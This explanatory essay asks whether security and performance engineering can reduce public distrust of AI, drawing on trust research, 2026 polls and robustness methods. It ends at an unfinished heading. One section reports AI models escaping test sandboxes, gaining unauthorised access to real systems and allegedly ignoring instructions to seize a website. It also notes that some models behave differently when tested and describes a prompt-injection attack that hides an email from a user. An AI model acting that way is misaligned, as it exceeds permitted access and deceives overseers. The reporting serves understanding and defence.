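# Security and performance engineering as a response to public distrust of AI

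## What trust, distrust and trustworthiness mean for an AI system

Security and performance engineering is the work of making a computer system hard to attack, able to protect personal data and reliable at its task. Companies and governments also present it as an answer to public distrust of artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that if people fear leaks, attacks and errors, reducing these problems will reduce the fear. But the fear may not fall even where the engineering succeeds, so whether it does is a question for psychology rather than computer science.

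Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI adviser that asks about their savings and their appetite for risk and then invests for them. The bank hires outside specialists, who spend a month trying to extract account data and trick the program into bad trades, and they fail. One customer never hears about the test. Another reads a line about it in the bank's app and assumes that the marketing department made it up. The adviser has passed a hard test, but neither customer's opinion of it has changed. This is plausible because Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, found that a certificate or a mathematical proof made almost no difference to people's trust in such a program.

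### Trust and its relatives

Most researchers start from a definition of trust that comes from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters, and without needing to monitor or control it. For an AI system, this means a person's willingness to rely on the system when something is at stake and they cannot fully check it. A customer who tries out an AI financial adviser with pretend money has nothing to lose, so her behaviour is weak evidence of whether she trusts it.

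Reliance is behaviour, such as following advice, handing over money or sharing data. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with autopilots and similar machinery, distinguish it from trust, which they treat as an attitude, because many other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to switch it on. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, uses "trust" to mean reliance itself, so two studies with "trust" in their titles may have measured different things.

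An AI system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves people's reliance for a given purpose, whatever they believe about it. Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness.

Distrust is the expectation that a system, or those who run it, will cause harm or fail. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes distrust from a lack of trust, because someone who lacks trust may have no belief about the system, whereas someone who distrusts it has a negative belief. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reports support for this distinction from a study that tested trust questionnaires on AI, where the answers fell into two clusters, one for trust and one for distrust. Yet he cites an estimate that only 6% of papers on human–AI interaction measure distrust, a gap that matters here because the engineering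 is meant to reduce distrust.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues identified three grounds on which people judge someone trustworthy. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Each can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

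Security and performance work mainly provides evidence of ability. The bank's test is evidence that its adviser can resist attackers, and an accuracy audit would be evidence that it can pick investments. Neither does much to address a customer's suspicion that the bank steers her towards the funds with the highest fees or sells what it learns about her. Even if the bank keeps every outsider away from her data, it still has the data itself. Some privacy techniques help a little more because they stop the bank from reading the information, but they only reduce her need for a benevolent bank and give her no evidence that the bank is benevolent. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that certification labels will mainly affect judgements of competence and reliability, and will have less effect on any emotional bond.

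Even within ability, competence at one task is little evidence of competence at another. *Relative Importance of Trustworthiness Factors* gives the example of an organisation that keeps precise and thorough records but may not store them in line with data protection law. Similarly, an AI system's resistance to hackers is not evidence that it gives good investment advice.

Practical changes can shift all three judgements at once. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months and found that their trust in top management rose after the firm introduced a more acceptable appraisal system. Perceived ability, benevolence and integrity statistically accounted for the link between employees' views of the system and their trust. The study was a quasi-experiment without random assignment, so other differences between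 the groups may have contributed. The employees also experienced the new system directly, whereas a bank's customers have no direct experience of a security test.

### From an engineering change to a changed mind

Six things have to happen before better engineering alters what people think and do.

1. The system improves. This can fail unnoticed when the test does not resemble real use. Jacovi and colleagues set a strict standard: an evaluation deserves trust only if a system cannot pass it without being capable of what people will count on it to do. An adviser that withstands last year's attacks may not meet that standard.
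2. Someone produces evidence of the improvement. Auditors write mostly for regulators and other experts, as de Almeida and colleagues note, and customers can do little with the result. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined range, is stronger evidence than any finite set of tests. To a layperson, Tausch and colleagues observe, the proof is as opaque as the AI.
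3. People receive the evidence. The bank may publish its report on a page that only investors visit.
4. They believe its source. Most customers have to take an expert's word, which Jacovi and colleagues describe as trust by proxy. Whether the expert deserves belief is then a question about people and institutions, and a customer who knows that the bank paid for the test has some reason for doubt.
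5. They revise their view of the system. A customer may accept every word of the report and still find that it answers a question she never asked, because her worry was about fees.
6. They act. She may think better of the adviser and keep her money out of it anyway, since the sum is her whole pension. Or she may have used it all along because the bank closed her branch, in which case her behaviour has little room to change.

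Each step depends on the one before it, so the losses multiply. If half of the customers see the test result, half of those believe it, and half of the believers change their minds, then one customer in eight has a changed mind. An experiment that shows the result to every participant removes the first loss, so it will tend to overstate the message's effect on the bank's real customers.

### How people judge a system they cannot inspect

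*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents the trustworthiness assessment model, a theory of how people use evidence to judge whether a system is trustworthy. Its core comes from psychological work on how people judge one another. People can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from cues such as a colourful wardrobe and a talkative manner. They judge a system's trustworthiness in the same way, from cues such as an accuracy figure, a company logo, a crash or a colleague's remark. The trustworthiness they perceive may therefore differ noticeably from the system's actual trustworthiness.

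A person's judgement of a system's trustworthiness is accurate only under four conditions. The cues must be relevant, meaning that they vary with trustworthiness, and available, and the person must detect them and give them the right weight. A human-like manner is not a relevant cue, because a designer can give it to any system, good or bad. Information about training data may be behind a link so faint that nobody clicks on it. People can also weight cues wrongly. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments in which lay people's views depended more on a small sample of their own experiences than on results from large-scale testing.

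The bank's customer meets the security test as a secondary cue, the model's term for a sign that comes from somebody else's assessment. Secondary cues save effort, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them, and people's standards differ. In the paper's example, a novice may reasonably trust a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, because it beats the novice's own judgement, while an expert requires 95%. A single "trustworthy AI" label can also hide differences in how well a system works for different people. Suppose a person with light skin and a person with dark skin both want a skin-cancer detector to be right 90% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it is good enough only for the first person. Secondary cues can also be fraudulent, as the data were in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

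After the assessment, a person has some favourable judgements, some unfavourable ones and some remaining uncertainty. Trust begins when the favourable share passes a personal threshold, which is lower for people who are naturally trusting. A separate threshold, which rises with the risks, determines whether the person acts. A security report can therefore turn a customer's uncertainty on one point into a good opinion without leading her to trust the adviser, let alone use it.

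This proposal is conceptual and leaves open how people combine cues. Early applications fit it reasonably well. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues used it to study medical agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Participants' judgements varied with their benchmarks and with how they looked for cues, and third-party involvement in development and testing had a crucial influence. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares a university's own chatbot with ChatGPT, extends the reasoning to privacy: people also infer from cues how private a system is, and they may be wrong.

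### Why more trust is not always better

A person can arrive at the right level of trust by luck, so Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust by its cause. They use "contract" to mean a particular behaviour that someone counts on, such as keeping account data secret. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if this capability caused it, so that changing the capability would change the trust.

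Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But a user who trusts a model because of its interface would still trust it if someone made the model worse, so her trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted.

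Trust can thus be calibrated without being warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise expects warranted trust to be mostly appropriate, but not all appropriate trust to be warranted. The difference matters for the bank because customers who trust a secure adviser based on its logo will not notice when an update makes it insecure.

Raising trust in a system that does not deserve it is therefore a failure, even if polls improve. Lee and See open their review with two accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Too little trust also causes problems. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost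 much of the benefit. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) names appropriately calibrated trust as the goal, which means avoiding both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust.

If the bank's adviser leaks information, a customer's distrust protects her. An advertisement that persuades her to trust the adviser while it still leaks harms her, but a study that measured only trust would count the advertisement as a success. Refusing to use AI is not always a mistake, either. Irlenbusch points out that resistance to AI may express a principle, such as a concern for dignity or for one's own agency, and no test result can resolve an objection of that kind.

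### What a study has to measure

Attitude, intention and behaviour are different outcomes. Researchers can measure a customer's attitude by asking how far she trusts the adviser, her intention by asking whether she would use it, and her behaviour by recording how much money she transfers. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

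Each measure of trust has weaknesses. Schlicker and colleagues note that a widely used questionnaire on trust in automation mixes questions about trust with others about trustworthiness and familiarity. People can state an intention without having to act on it. Behaviour can also mislead, though it seems the firmest evidence. Irlenbusch warns that sharing data does not by itself show trust, because people also share when they are inattentive, when competition pushes them to, or when a privacy menu gives them a feeling of control.

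Much of the evidence on labels and guarantees comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a description and then ask them all the same questions. For example, in the first study by de Almeida and colleagues, 128 people considered the use of AI with or without a certification label and reported their trust and their intention to use it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference larger than chance would produce to the label. However, these experiments are artificial, since participants usually have nothing of their own at risk.

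An effect size expresses how large such a difference is. For yes-or-no answers it is often a gap in percentage points. For rating scales, researchers commonly divide the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A confidence interval shows how precisely the study has estimated the effect. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

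Suppose 200 customers who read about the security test rate their trust at an average of 4.3 on a seven-point scale, 200 who did not read about it average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d is 0.2, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from just above zero to about 0.6 points. With only 50 customers in each group, the same averages give an interval from about −0.3 to 0.9, which includes both no effect and an effect three times as large as the one observed. A study that small could find "no significant effect" of the security test, and we would still know little about whether the test affects trust.

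## Finding out what people distrust and whether engineering can address it

To reduce customers' distrust of its AI adviser, a bank first has to find out what they object to. Hearing that the adviser withstood a month of attacks may reassure customers who fear hackers, but it doesn't address the concerns of those who expect the adviser to replace their local branch.

One way to sort such concerns is to ask whether the person would still have grounds for them if the engineers succeeded completely.

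- Engineering can reduce concerns about data leaks, wrong answers and attacks. In all of these the system fails, and a better system fails less often.
- It can only partly reduce concerns about misuse by other people. When a fraudster gets a chatbot to write scam emails, the chatbot is doing what it does for honest users. The company can train it to refuse and can watch for abuse, but the fraudster can switch to another chatbot.
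- It does not touch job losses, or dislike of the companies and their leaders. It may even make the fear of job losses worse, since a more accurate system can replace more people.

Privacy is the hardest concern to classify, because people use the word for several different worries. Better security helps a customer who fears that hackers will steal her conversations with the bank's AI adviser, but not one who fears that the bank will use them to sell her a mortgage.

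It is often easier to tell whether engineering can address a concern when people describe it in their own words than when they choose from a pollster's list. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of American and British consumers, quotes some of them. One British man wanted to know what chatbots save and who can see it, and to be able to delete his history with one click. Engineers can build most of that. An American woman complained that technology bosses were willing to harm society for money, which engineers can't fix. An American man wrote, "Nothing makes me feel better about AI." F-Secure picked these comments, so they illustrate the range of concerns but not how common each one is.

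### Sorting the 2026 surveys

The longest list of complaints comes from the polling company Morning Consult. On 6 May 2026, it asked a nationally representative sample of 1,048 US adults which of 16 negative statements about US AI companies they agreed with (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). The table lists the statements in shortened form, sorted by whether better engineering could reduce the concern.

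| Concern about US AI companies | Agree | Could engineering reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| People use their products to spread misinformation or fakes | 39% | Partly |
| They collect and misuse personal data | 33% | Partly |
| People develop unhealthy relationships with their products | 31% | Partly |
| Their products serve mass surveillance, or will | 30% | Partly |
| They waste electricity and water | 29% | Partly |
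| Their products could end human civilisation | 20% | Partly |
| Their products threaten jobs | 38% | No |
| They downplay legitimate concerns about risks | 33% | No |
| They train AI on people's data without clear consent | 32% | No |
| They threaten creative industries | 32% | No |
| They are moving too fast | 31% | No |
| They put profit before the public good | 31% | No |
| They have too much influence | 30% | No |
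| Untrustworthy people run them | 28% | No |
| They force their products on consumers | 23% | No |
| Their products threaten the economy | 20% | No |

Engineering could partly address six of the 16 concerns and could not address the other ten. Some of these placements are debatable, but moving two or three would not change the totals much.

However, the list has no statement about wrong answers or hackers. Respondents could not choose the concerns that engineers are best placed to fix, so the table partly reflects what the pollsters thought to ask.

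Laughlin writes that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, but the report's headline figure of 63% combines 36% who do not trust it at all with 27% who trust it a little. People in the second group do not necessarily distrust it.

A survey about governments gives engineers more to work with. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added a question on AI to its 2025 survey of trust in public institutions. It asked people to think about how government agencies could use AI in future, and then: "how confident are you that they will achieve the following outcomes?" Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and the OECD counted 6 or more as confident. On average across its member countries, the shares were:

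| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Confidence was lowest on data protection, where security engineering has most to offer. But the survey item covered protection from "unauthorised access or misuse", so the answers don't separate concern about hackers from concern about prying officials. A quarter of respondents were neutral or did not know, so many people have no firm view for a government to change. The OECD describes the 35% who were confident of none of the six outcomes as very sceptical, though this group seems to include people who answered "don't know" for all six.

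The ranking of concerns also depends on whether people have to choose between them. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* describes a survey of 2,012 US adults on 12–16 March 2026. The survey used maximum-difference scaling, in which people typically see a few statements at a time and pick the most and least important. People's top priorities for companies were preventing harm, deception and manipulation, then keeping humans in charge, then protecting personal data. All three ranked above workforce disruption, whereas jobs came second on Morning Consult's list. The two surveys asked different things, since a person can want companies to put privacy first without distrusting them over it. Just Capital's online sample also wasn't random. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from Morning Consult's list that people care little about safety.

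### Distrust of the people in charge

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked US adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing the web or running programs.) Of those polled, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI and 33% about agents. Keeping an agent under control is an engineering problem, although nobody has fully solved it. Engineers can do less about humans using AI to cause harm, which was the more common concern.

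In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. At least 60% of respondents must therefore have both lacked trust in the leaders and wanted the standards. So most people who distrust the leaders do care whether the systems are safe, and they want someone other than the companies to set the standards. We can't tell from the poll whether they would trust AI more once companies had met those standards.

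The reasons for distrust of leaders are harder to identify. On 13 November 2026, the polling company YouGov asked Americans a single question about how trustworthy, "in general", they rate the leaders of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). The words "in general" combine competence, honesty and good intentions into one rating. Someone who thinks a chief executive is brilliant but dishonest can't express both opinions, and a company couldn't tell from a low rating whether better engineering would help.

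Answers to a narrower question suggest that young people distrust the character of AI executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a poll for CNBC that asked more than 1,000 US adults aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted of nine technology executives, but only 35% trusted him, and 69% chose "don't trust" for OpenAI's Sam Altman. Acting responsibly depends mostly on integrity and benevolence rather than ability.

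### What non-users say about a security guarantee

In April 2026, F-Secure surveyed 1,500 consumers, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Of the 280 who did not use AI chatbots, 51.4% said they would not use one even with a strong security guarantee. A sample of that size gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 57%.

The non-users' reasons help to explain this. About 43% said they did not trust chatbots, and almost as many said they did not need them. Only 24% mentioned wrong information, 16% scams and 12% stored conversations. F-Secure then compared the 73 people who cited distrust but not lack of need with the 72 who cited lack of need but not distrust. In the distrustful group, 70% would still refuse after a guarantee, compared with 51% in the other group. The guarantee therefore appealed less to the people it was meant to reassure. The groups are small, though,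 and F-Secure estimates that the true gap is between about 3 and 34 percentage points.

F-Secure sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in what people say about security. The 51.4% figure goes against that interest, which makes it a little more believable. F-Secure also reported that the features non-users most wanted were scam detection (46%) and protection against the storage or sharing of their data (45%). That result calls for more caution because these features resemble what a security company sells.

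The question also has no comparison group. Some of the non-users who were open to using chatbots might have said the same without a guarantee. To measure the guarantee's effect, F-Secure would have had to ask some non-users, without mentioning security, whether they expected to start using chatbots.

People may also act differently from how they answer a survey. Someone who rules out chatbots may use one next year because her employer installs it, and someone who likes the idea of a guarantee may never try a chatbot that offers it. Concerns don't necessarily stop people from using chatbots, since 84% of active users had two or more concerns and still used them at least weekly.

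### An experiment on what makes an AI company trustworthy

Surveys can list people's concerns, but they are poor at showing how much each one matters to a person's overall judgement. Researchers can study this by inventing companies, varying their features and seeing how people's opinions change. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho did this with 600 people in Singapore in February 2024 and published the results in 2025 as *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* in the *Journal of Behavioral Economics for Policy*.

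Participants read short descriptions, called vignettes, of fictional AI companies and graded each company. Every vignette covered the same five characteristics, each with three levels, which makes 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40 of them. The researchers treated the first 13 as practice, without telling participants, and analysed the remaining 27, for a total of 16,200 grades. Because they varied the characteristics independently, they could estimate how much each one added to a company's grade.

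| Characteristic | Lowest level | Gain at middle level | Gain at highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No explanation of how its AI works | +0.87 (selective explanations) | +1.82 (full explanations) |
| Benevolence | No vision of benefits to society, ignores customer feedback | +0.69 (has the vision) | +1.52 (also uses the feedback) |
| Standards | Follows its own internal rules | +0.47 (national standards) | +0.62 (international standards) |
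| Data quality | Trains on a little public data | +0.43 (a lot of public data) | +0.02 (a little data made for the task) |
| Reliability | Works in standard environments | +0.12 (also in certain complex ones) | +0.14 (also in a variety of complex ones) |

These differences are large, since a company at the lowest level on everything had an estimated grade of about 2.9. Full explanations added about 13 times as much as the highest level of reliability. Companies that gave full explanations and used customer feedback earned roughly 0.4 points on top of the two separate gains. The gain of 0.02 for purpose-made data was too small to distinguish from zero.

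The researchers then had participants choose between pairs of companies that were average except for one feature each. When that feature was a strength, participants trusted the transparent company more in 72% of its comparisons, the benevolent one in 65%, and the reliable one in only 38%. When it was a weakness, they most often preferred the company with weak reliability (64% of the time) and least often the one that explained nothing (37%).

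Prissé and colleagues suggest that technical performance mattered little because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their own limited needs. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the researchers never asked participants how well they thought the products worked. More importantly, participants did not need to assume this, since even at the lowest level of reliability, the vignette stated that the company's technology could perform its tasks in standard environments. Nobody read about a product that gave wrong answers, broke down or leaked data. The experiment compared adequate products with more versatile ones, and most people have little use for the extra versatility.

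The same problem affects the comparison between characteristics. Transparency ranged from none to full explanations, while reliability ranged from good enough to excellent. If the lowest level of reliability had been "gives customers wrong advice one time in five", reliability might have had a far larger effect. A proper test of the explanation would include products that fail. It would also ask participants how well they expected each product to work and check whether those with the highest expectations gave reliability the least weight.

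Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that people generally assume AI is competent. In F-Secure's survey, 42% of chatbot users said they sometimes felt uncertain because they could not tell whether an answer was accurate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites earlier work by Glikson and Woolley that found reliability essential to trust in AI. Neither finding directly contradicts the Singapore result, since the populations and questions differ, but they make it unlikely that people stop caring about performance when a system might fail.

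Another explanation from Prissé and colleagues is that participants knew they could not judge technical claims and preferred to leave that to society and its institutions. This would fit the gains for national and international standards. It would also explain why participants rewarded companies for giving explanations they were never shown, though real explanations might have bored or alarmed them.

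The experiment suggests that if the bank's adviser already works, advertising that it can also handle unusual markets will win little trust. Explaining how it chooses investments, and acting on customers' complaints, may win more. But the participants came from Telegram groups for people who take part in experiments. They probably included many students, and none had money at stake. The experiment also does not show how customers would react to a leak.

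### Whether the distrust is accurate

A company should find out whether public distrust is justified before trying to reduce it. In 2026, two leading AI developers gave the public good reason to doubt that they could control their own systems.

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in July that models it was evaluating had hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and datasets. The models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation. Claude's task was to break into fictional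 targets in a simulation. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm.

Only six of the runs were involved, or about one in 23,500, but in the most serious case Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic discovered it only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. So for at least part of that time, Anthropic could have sincerely assured the public that its tests were properly sealed off and been wrong.

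Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to operational failures rather than to models pursuing goals of their own. It adds that the safeguards on its public products, which it had switched off for the tests, would have blocked the behaviour. When they saw signs that a target was real, an older model carried on, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and it was still arranging an outside review at the time of its report.

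These events are strong evidence that autonomous agents can do harm, the fear that 33% of Quinnipiac's respondents put first. They also justify doubts about how well developers supervise their systems and contractors. They are weak evidence that an ordinary chatbot leaks its users' conversations, since Anthropic's test systems had no access to customer data. They count slightly in favour of Anthropic's honesty, because it reported break-ins that the victims had missed.

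They also make it harder to reassure the public with security testing, because the harm happened during tests meant to find out what the models could do before release. A company that tells people "we test our models' hacking skills" now has to explain how it keeps those tests from hurting anyone.

People who expect regulators to deal with such problems may be too optimistic for now. In September the European Commission, the EU's executive body, was already looking into an earlier case. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly ignored instructions in May and taken control of a German website. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the test escapes. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic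 replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. However, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both breaches happened during testing.

People who distrust AI agents because of these events have an accurate belief, and developers should change it by improving their systems until it is no longer true. Anthropic's account lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before a test begins and monitoring tests as they run. Developers should put such measures in place before they try to improve their reputation.

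## Testing whether an AI system withstands attack and unusual inputs

Engineering can reduce some concerns, including fear of hackers, and a bank can test whether it has reduced that fear. For the bank's AI adviser, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. The bank writes a threat model, a statement of what it must protect and from whom. An attacker might want account data, a transfer or a bad trade, and might be able to chat with the adviser or publish a web page that it reads.
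2. It defines failure precisely enough to count. People will argue over whether the adviser "behaved unsafely", but a program can check whether it started a transfer that the customer did not request.
3. It chooses tests. Some cover accidents, such as typing errors, garbled documents or a market crash unlike anything in the training data. Others are red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail.
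4. It runs the tests on the version that customers will use, in realistic conditions, since some models recognise tests and behave differently in them.
5. It fixes what went wrong, perhaps by retraining the model or by removing its power to move money without confirmation.
6. It retests with new attacks as well as the old ones, because a fix that blocks one wording may let a paraphrase through.
7. After release, it watches for suspicious behaviour, pays outsiders who report flaws, and repeats the tests whenever the model or the attackers' methods change.

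The same adviser can pass under one threat model and fail under another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can see everything inside a model, attackers who see its outputs and the scores behind them, and attackers who see only its final answers. It assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Computer security usually assumes that attackers know the defence, because one that depends on secrecy fails once its design leaks or somebody works it out.

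Accidents and attacks need different tests. If a cheque scanner correctly reads 999 out of 1,000 smudged cheques, the bank can tolerate the errors caused by accidental smudges. But a forger will look for a smudge that the scanner misreads and use it every time.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. Prompt injection is the greater worry for the bank's customers, because the victim may only have asked about a fund.

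*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. One email is a fake advertisement with hidden instructions. The assistant obeys them, marking a message about a contract deadline as read and leaving it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

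Users usually see only the final answer, so the researchers required most attacks to stay hidden as well as cause harm. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the assistant had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. An attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. The researchers took that threshold from earlier competitions rather than tuning it on their own data, and a different threshold would have changed the number of successes somewhat.

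OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

### A definition of robustness

Engineers can define robustness exactly for systems that sort inputs into classes, such as a program that labels photographs. The system F is robust at an input x, with radius r, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is less than r.

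In words, the output stays the same for every change to the input smaller than r. For images, a common measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The definition is demanding because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and nobody can try every way of changing them slightly.

The definition does not require the output to be correct. An adviser that rated every investment "low risk" would be perfectly robust and useless.

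Evidence of robustness comes in three main kinds.

| Evidence | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on samples | The inputs that testers tried, and others like them | Attackers can choose inputs unlike those in the test |
| Statistical guarantee | Every change smaller than a stated radius, with a stated level of confidence | It takes thousands of runs per input |
| Formal verification | Every input in a defined range | It is hard to carry out on large networks, and someone has to write the property as mathematics |

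### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing is the best-known method for producing a statistical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large a guarantee it can give. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each copy, asks the classifier to label them all and returns the most common label. The label then holds for every change to the original image smaller than

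r = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cat", so the runner-up can have at most 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

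The guarantee works because an attacker who alters the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies labelled "cat" can't change much. At worst, a shift of distance d lowers Φ⁻¹(p₁) by d/σ. Here Φ⁻¹(p₁) starts at 1.28 and σ is 0.5, so "cat" keeps its majority for any shift smaller than 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64.

That is a small distance for an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one colour value in one pixel by 64% of its range, and nothing else. Spread evenly over all 150,000 values, the same distance allows each to change by about 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A sticker on a road sign would change the image by much more than this.

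Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For 49% of the test images, the classifier gave the right label and the guarantee covered all changes smaller than 0.5. More noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it makes the images harder to recognise, so accuracy falls.

Estimating p₁ takes a lot of computation. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is above about 0.93, which gives a radius of 0.75 when the noise is 0.5. With 10,000 unanimous copies the radius rises to about 1.6, but the classifier has to run 10,000 times for one answer. There is also a small chance that the guarantee is false. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that these methods typically keep this chance below 0.1%, but calls that too high where security is critical.

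Even a valid guarantee covers less than its name suggests. In *Position*, a paper about what "certified robustness" does for security, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that the method can certify an image that an attacker has already altered. The certificate then guarantees that small further changes will leave the wrong label in place. It generally doesn't cover rotations of the image or hidden weaknesses planted during training. The researchers add that certificates can help attackers narrow their search by revealing where a successful attack can't be.

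### Proofs that cover a whole range of inputs

Formal verification uses calculation instead of random sampling. Suppose a tiny fraud detector flags a payment whenever its score, 2a − b, is above zero, and a payment has a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. An attacker can change each number by up to 0.1, so a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. Since this is above zero, the detector will flag the payment whatever changes the attacker makes within those limits.

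A verifier carries such ranges through a neural network layer by layer, but they become too wide. If the range for a is 0.2 wide and a later layer subtracts a from itself, the result is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only ranges will calculate a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Splitting the original range in half and checking each half separately narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. Repeated splitting may settle the question, but a large network can require too many pieces to check.

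Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, which had 13 tools. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property of a network or find an input that broke it before time ran out. A correct answer earned 10 points, running out of time earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The heavy penalty makes sense because a false proof may lead people to drop other precautions, which makes it worse than no proof.

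Even a correct proof about a neural network can fail in borderline cases, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the computers that run the networks round them. Earlier competitions therefore allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could find an exception to it, and both could count as right. The 2026 organisers tightened the rule but accept that some of these cases still depend on how a particular computer rounds. They describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

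### How far guarantees reach for large models

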